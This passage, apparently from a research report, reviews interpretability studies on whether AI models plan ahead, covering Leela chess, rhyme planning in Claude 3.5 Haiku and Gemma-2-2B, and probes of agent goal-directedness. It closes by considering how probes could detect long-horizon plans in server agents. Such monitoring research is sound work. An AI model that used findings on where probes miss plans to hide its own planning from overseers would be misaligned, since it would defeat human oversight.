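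Leela can also find the right move and not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads a choice of move from each layer of the network. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer, but the final layers replaced it, often with a safer move. The lookahead seemed to be working normally in these puzzles. A probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. When the researchers weakened the network's response to its opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

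A delayed-payoff test would have counted all of those puzzles as failures to look ahead. So an agent that falls into a myopic trap may have computed the consequences and then played safe out of habit.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known internal evidence of planning in language models comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

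The researchers studied the model through a simplified copy made of features, which are units that tend to respond to one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too. The same kind of change had no effect at any other position. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

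This is convincing evidence of planning over about half a dozen words, but it's unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some features. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are the successes.

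### The same rhyme without a plan

Nainani and colleagues based their two criteria for planning on this experiment. The first, future-token encoding, is that the model represents a later token before generating it. The second, precursor influence, is that this representation affects the words leading up to that token.

Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit", and no part of its computation met both criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model reached the final word. Both models wrote a sensible line that rhymed, so a reader couldn't tell from the poems that one model had planned and the other had improvised. This is about as close as anyone has come to finding real systems that behave like the two database agents from the beginning of the report.

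The same small model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When it wrote the comma after the list's name, it already represented the "1" that would select the second element several tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that representation, the model closed the bracket instead and its program failed the test.

Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, it planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The other 36 could not be classified. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, or because suppressing a feature made the model write nonsense.

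An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it was planning toward a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula, and suppressing that plan led it to write the right formula. The training seems to have helped the model choose better targets rather than taught it to plan. Six failures are too few to give more than a hint about what drives progress in larger models.

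Results from one model also may not hold for another. *Where's the Plan?* examined three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Information that could serve as a plan for the rhyme appeared at the line break as models got larger, but its strength and location varied a lot between families.

### False first steps

Plans may also be less stable at the start of a response than later. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue that a prompt written by a person leaves a model unsure how to continue, so its first plan depends heavily on general expectations. As the model's own text builds up, the plan shifts and then settles.

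Researchers asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 times in a row, and tried to predict upcoming guesses from the models' activations. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But predictions eight tokens ahead, or three guesses after the current one, improved as the sequence went on. Late in the sequence, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

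I don't put much weight on those last figures as evidence of planning. The models always chose their most likely token, so they may have settled into repetitive patterns that were easy to predict. Each analysis had only 69 sequences but thousands of activation values, which makes a close fit easier to get. Yan and colleagues also didn't change the activations to see whether the guesses changed.

The second experiment fits the idea of a biased start. When Llama-3.1-8B continued from 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10, the first number it added averaged −1.9. When it continued from numbers it had written itself, the average was 9.4. If this holds more widely, a test that looks for a plan only at the beginning of a task could miss one that forms later. Agents also keep reading text they didn't write, such as error messages, and nobody knows whether that disrupts their plans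 again.

### From a few words to hours of work

Some newer studies examine the internals of language models that take actions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for an internal signal of a model's decision to use a tool, then suppresses or injects that signal to see how the written reasoning changes. This helps test whether the reasoning explains a decision the model has already made, but the decision is about the model's next action rather than a distant one.

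*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated small grids with the whole map visible. Probes could decode longer plans more easily before the model reasoned in writing than after, when its activations held more information about the next move. A probe applied just before an action could therefore underestimate how far ahead the agent had planned.

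In the same grids, the agent reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But when two routes were equally short and one had a key it didn't need, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Keys are usually useful, so this looks more like habit than planning, even though the activations contained information about later moves.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* reports that on simple tasks, a model's activations can contain a rough idea of the final answer early in the written reasoning.

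These measurements all cover spans much shorter than a real job. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme about six words in advance. In the database migration, the change log at command nine matters at command 180, which is about 50,000 tokens later if each command takes 300 tokens of reasoning and output.

The Sokoban network had a much easier job than an agent working on a server, although its 50 steps may seem closer to that agent's work. The network saw the whole board, had only four possible moves and trained on 900,000 levels of one puzzle. Its memory also had a place for each square, so it was obvious where to look for the plan. The server agent has none of these advantages. It can't see most of the system, and it can't know the exact text of a command it will write in three hours.

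The agent's plan would have to be coarser, such as "copy the tables, compare them, then switch the website over". Researchers would need to guess which stages the agent represents before they could train a probe to find them. The agent might also keep part of the plan in its notes and read it back when needed, so its activations might hold very little of that part between readings.

Interventions are also harder in language-model agents. In Sokoban, the network often returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped changing its activations. A language-model agent keeps writing new text and getting new results from its tools, so the effect of an intervention at command nine could disappear long before command 180. Looking for an immediate effect is more practical. Researchers could change the agent's representation of whether the databases will match at the switchover, without changing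 anything it has read, and see whether it still turns on the change log.
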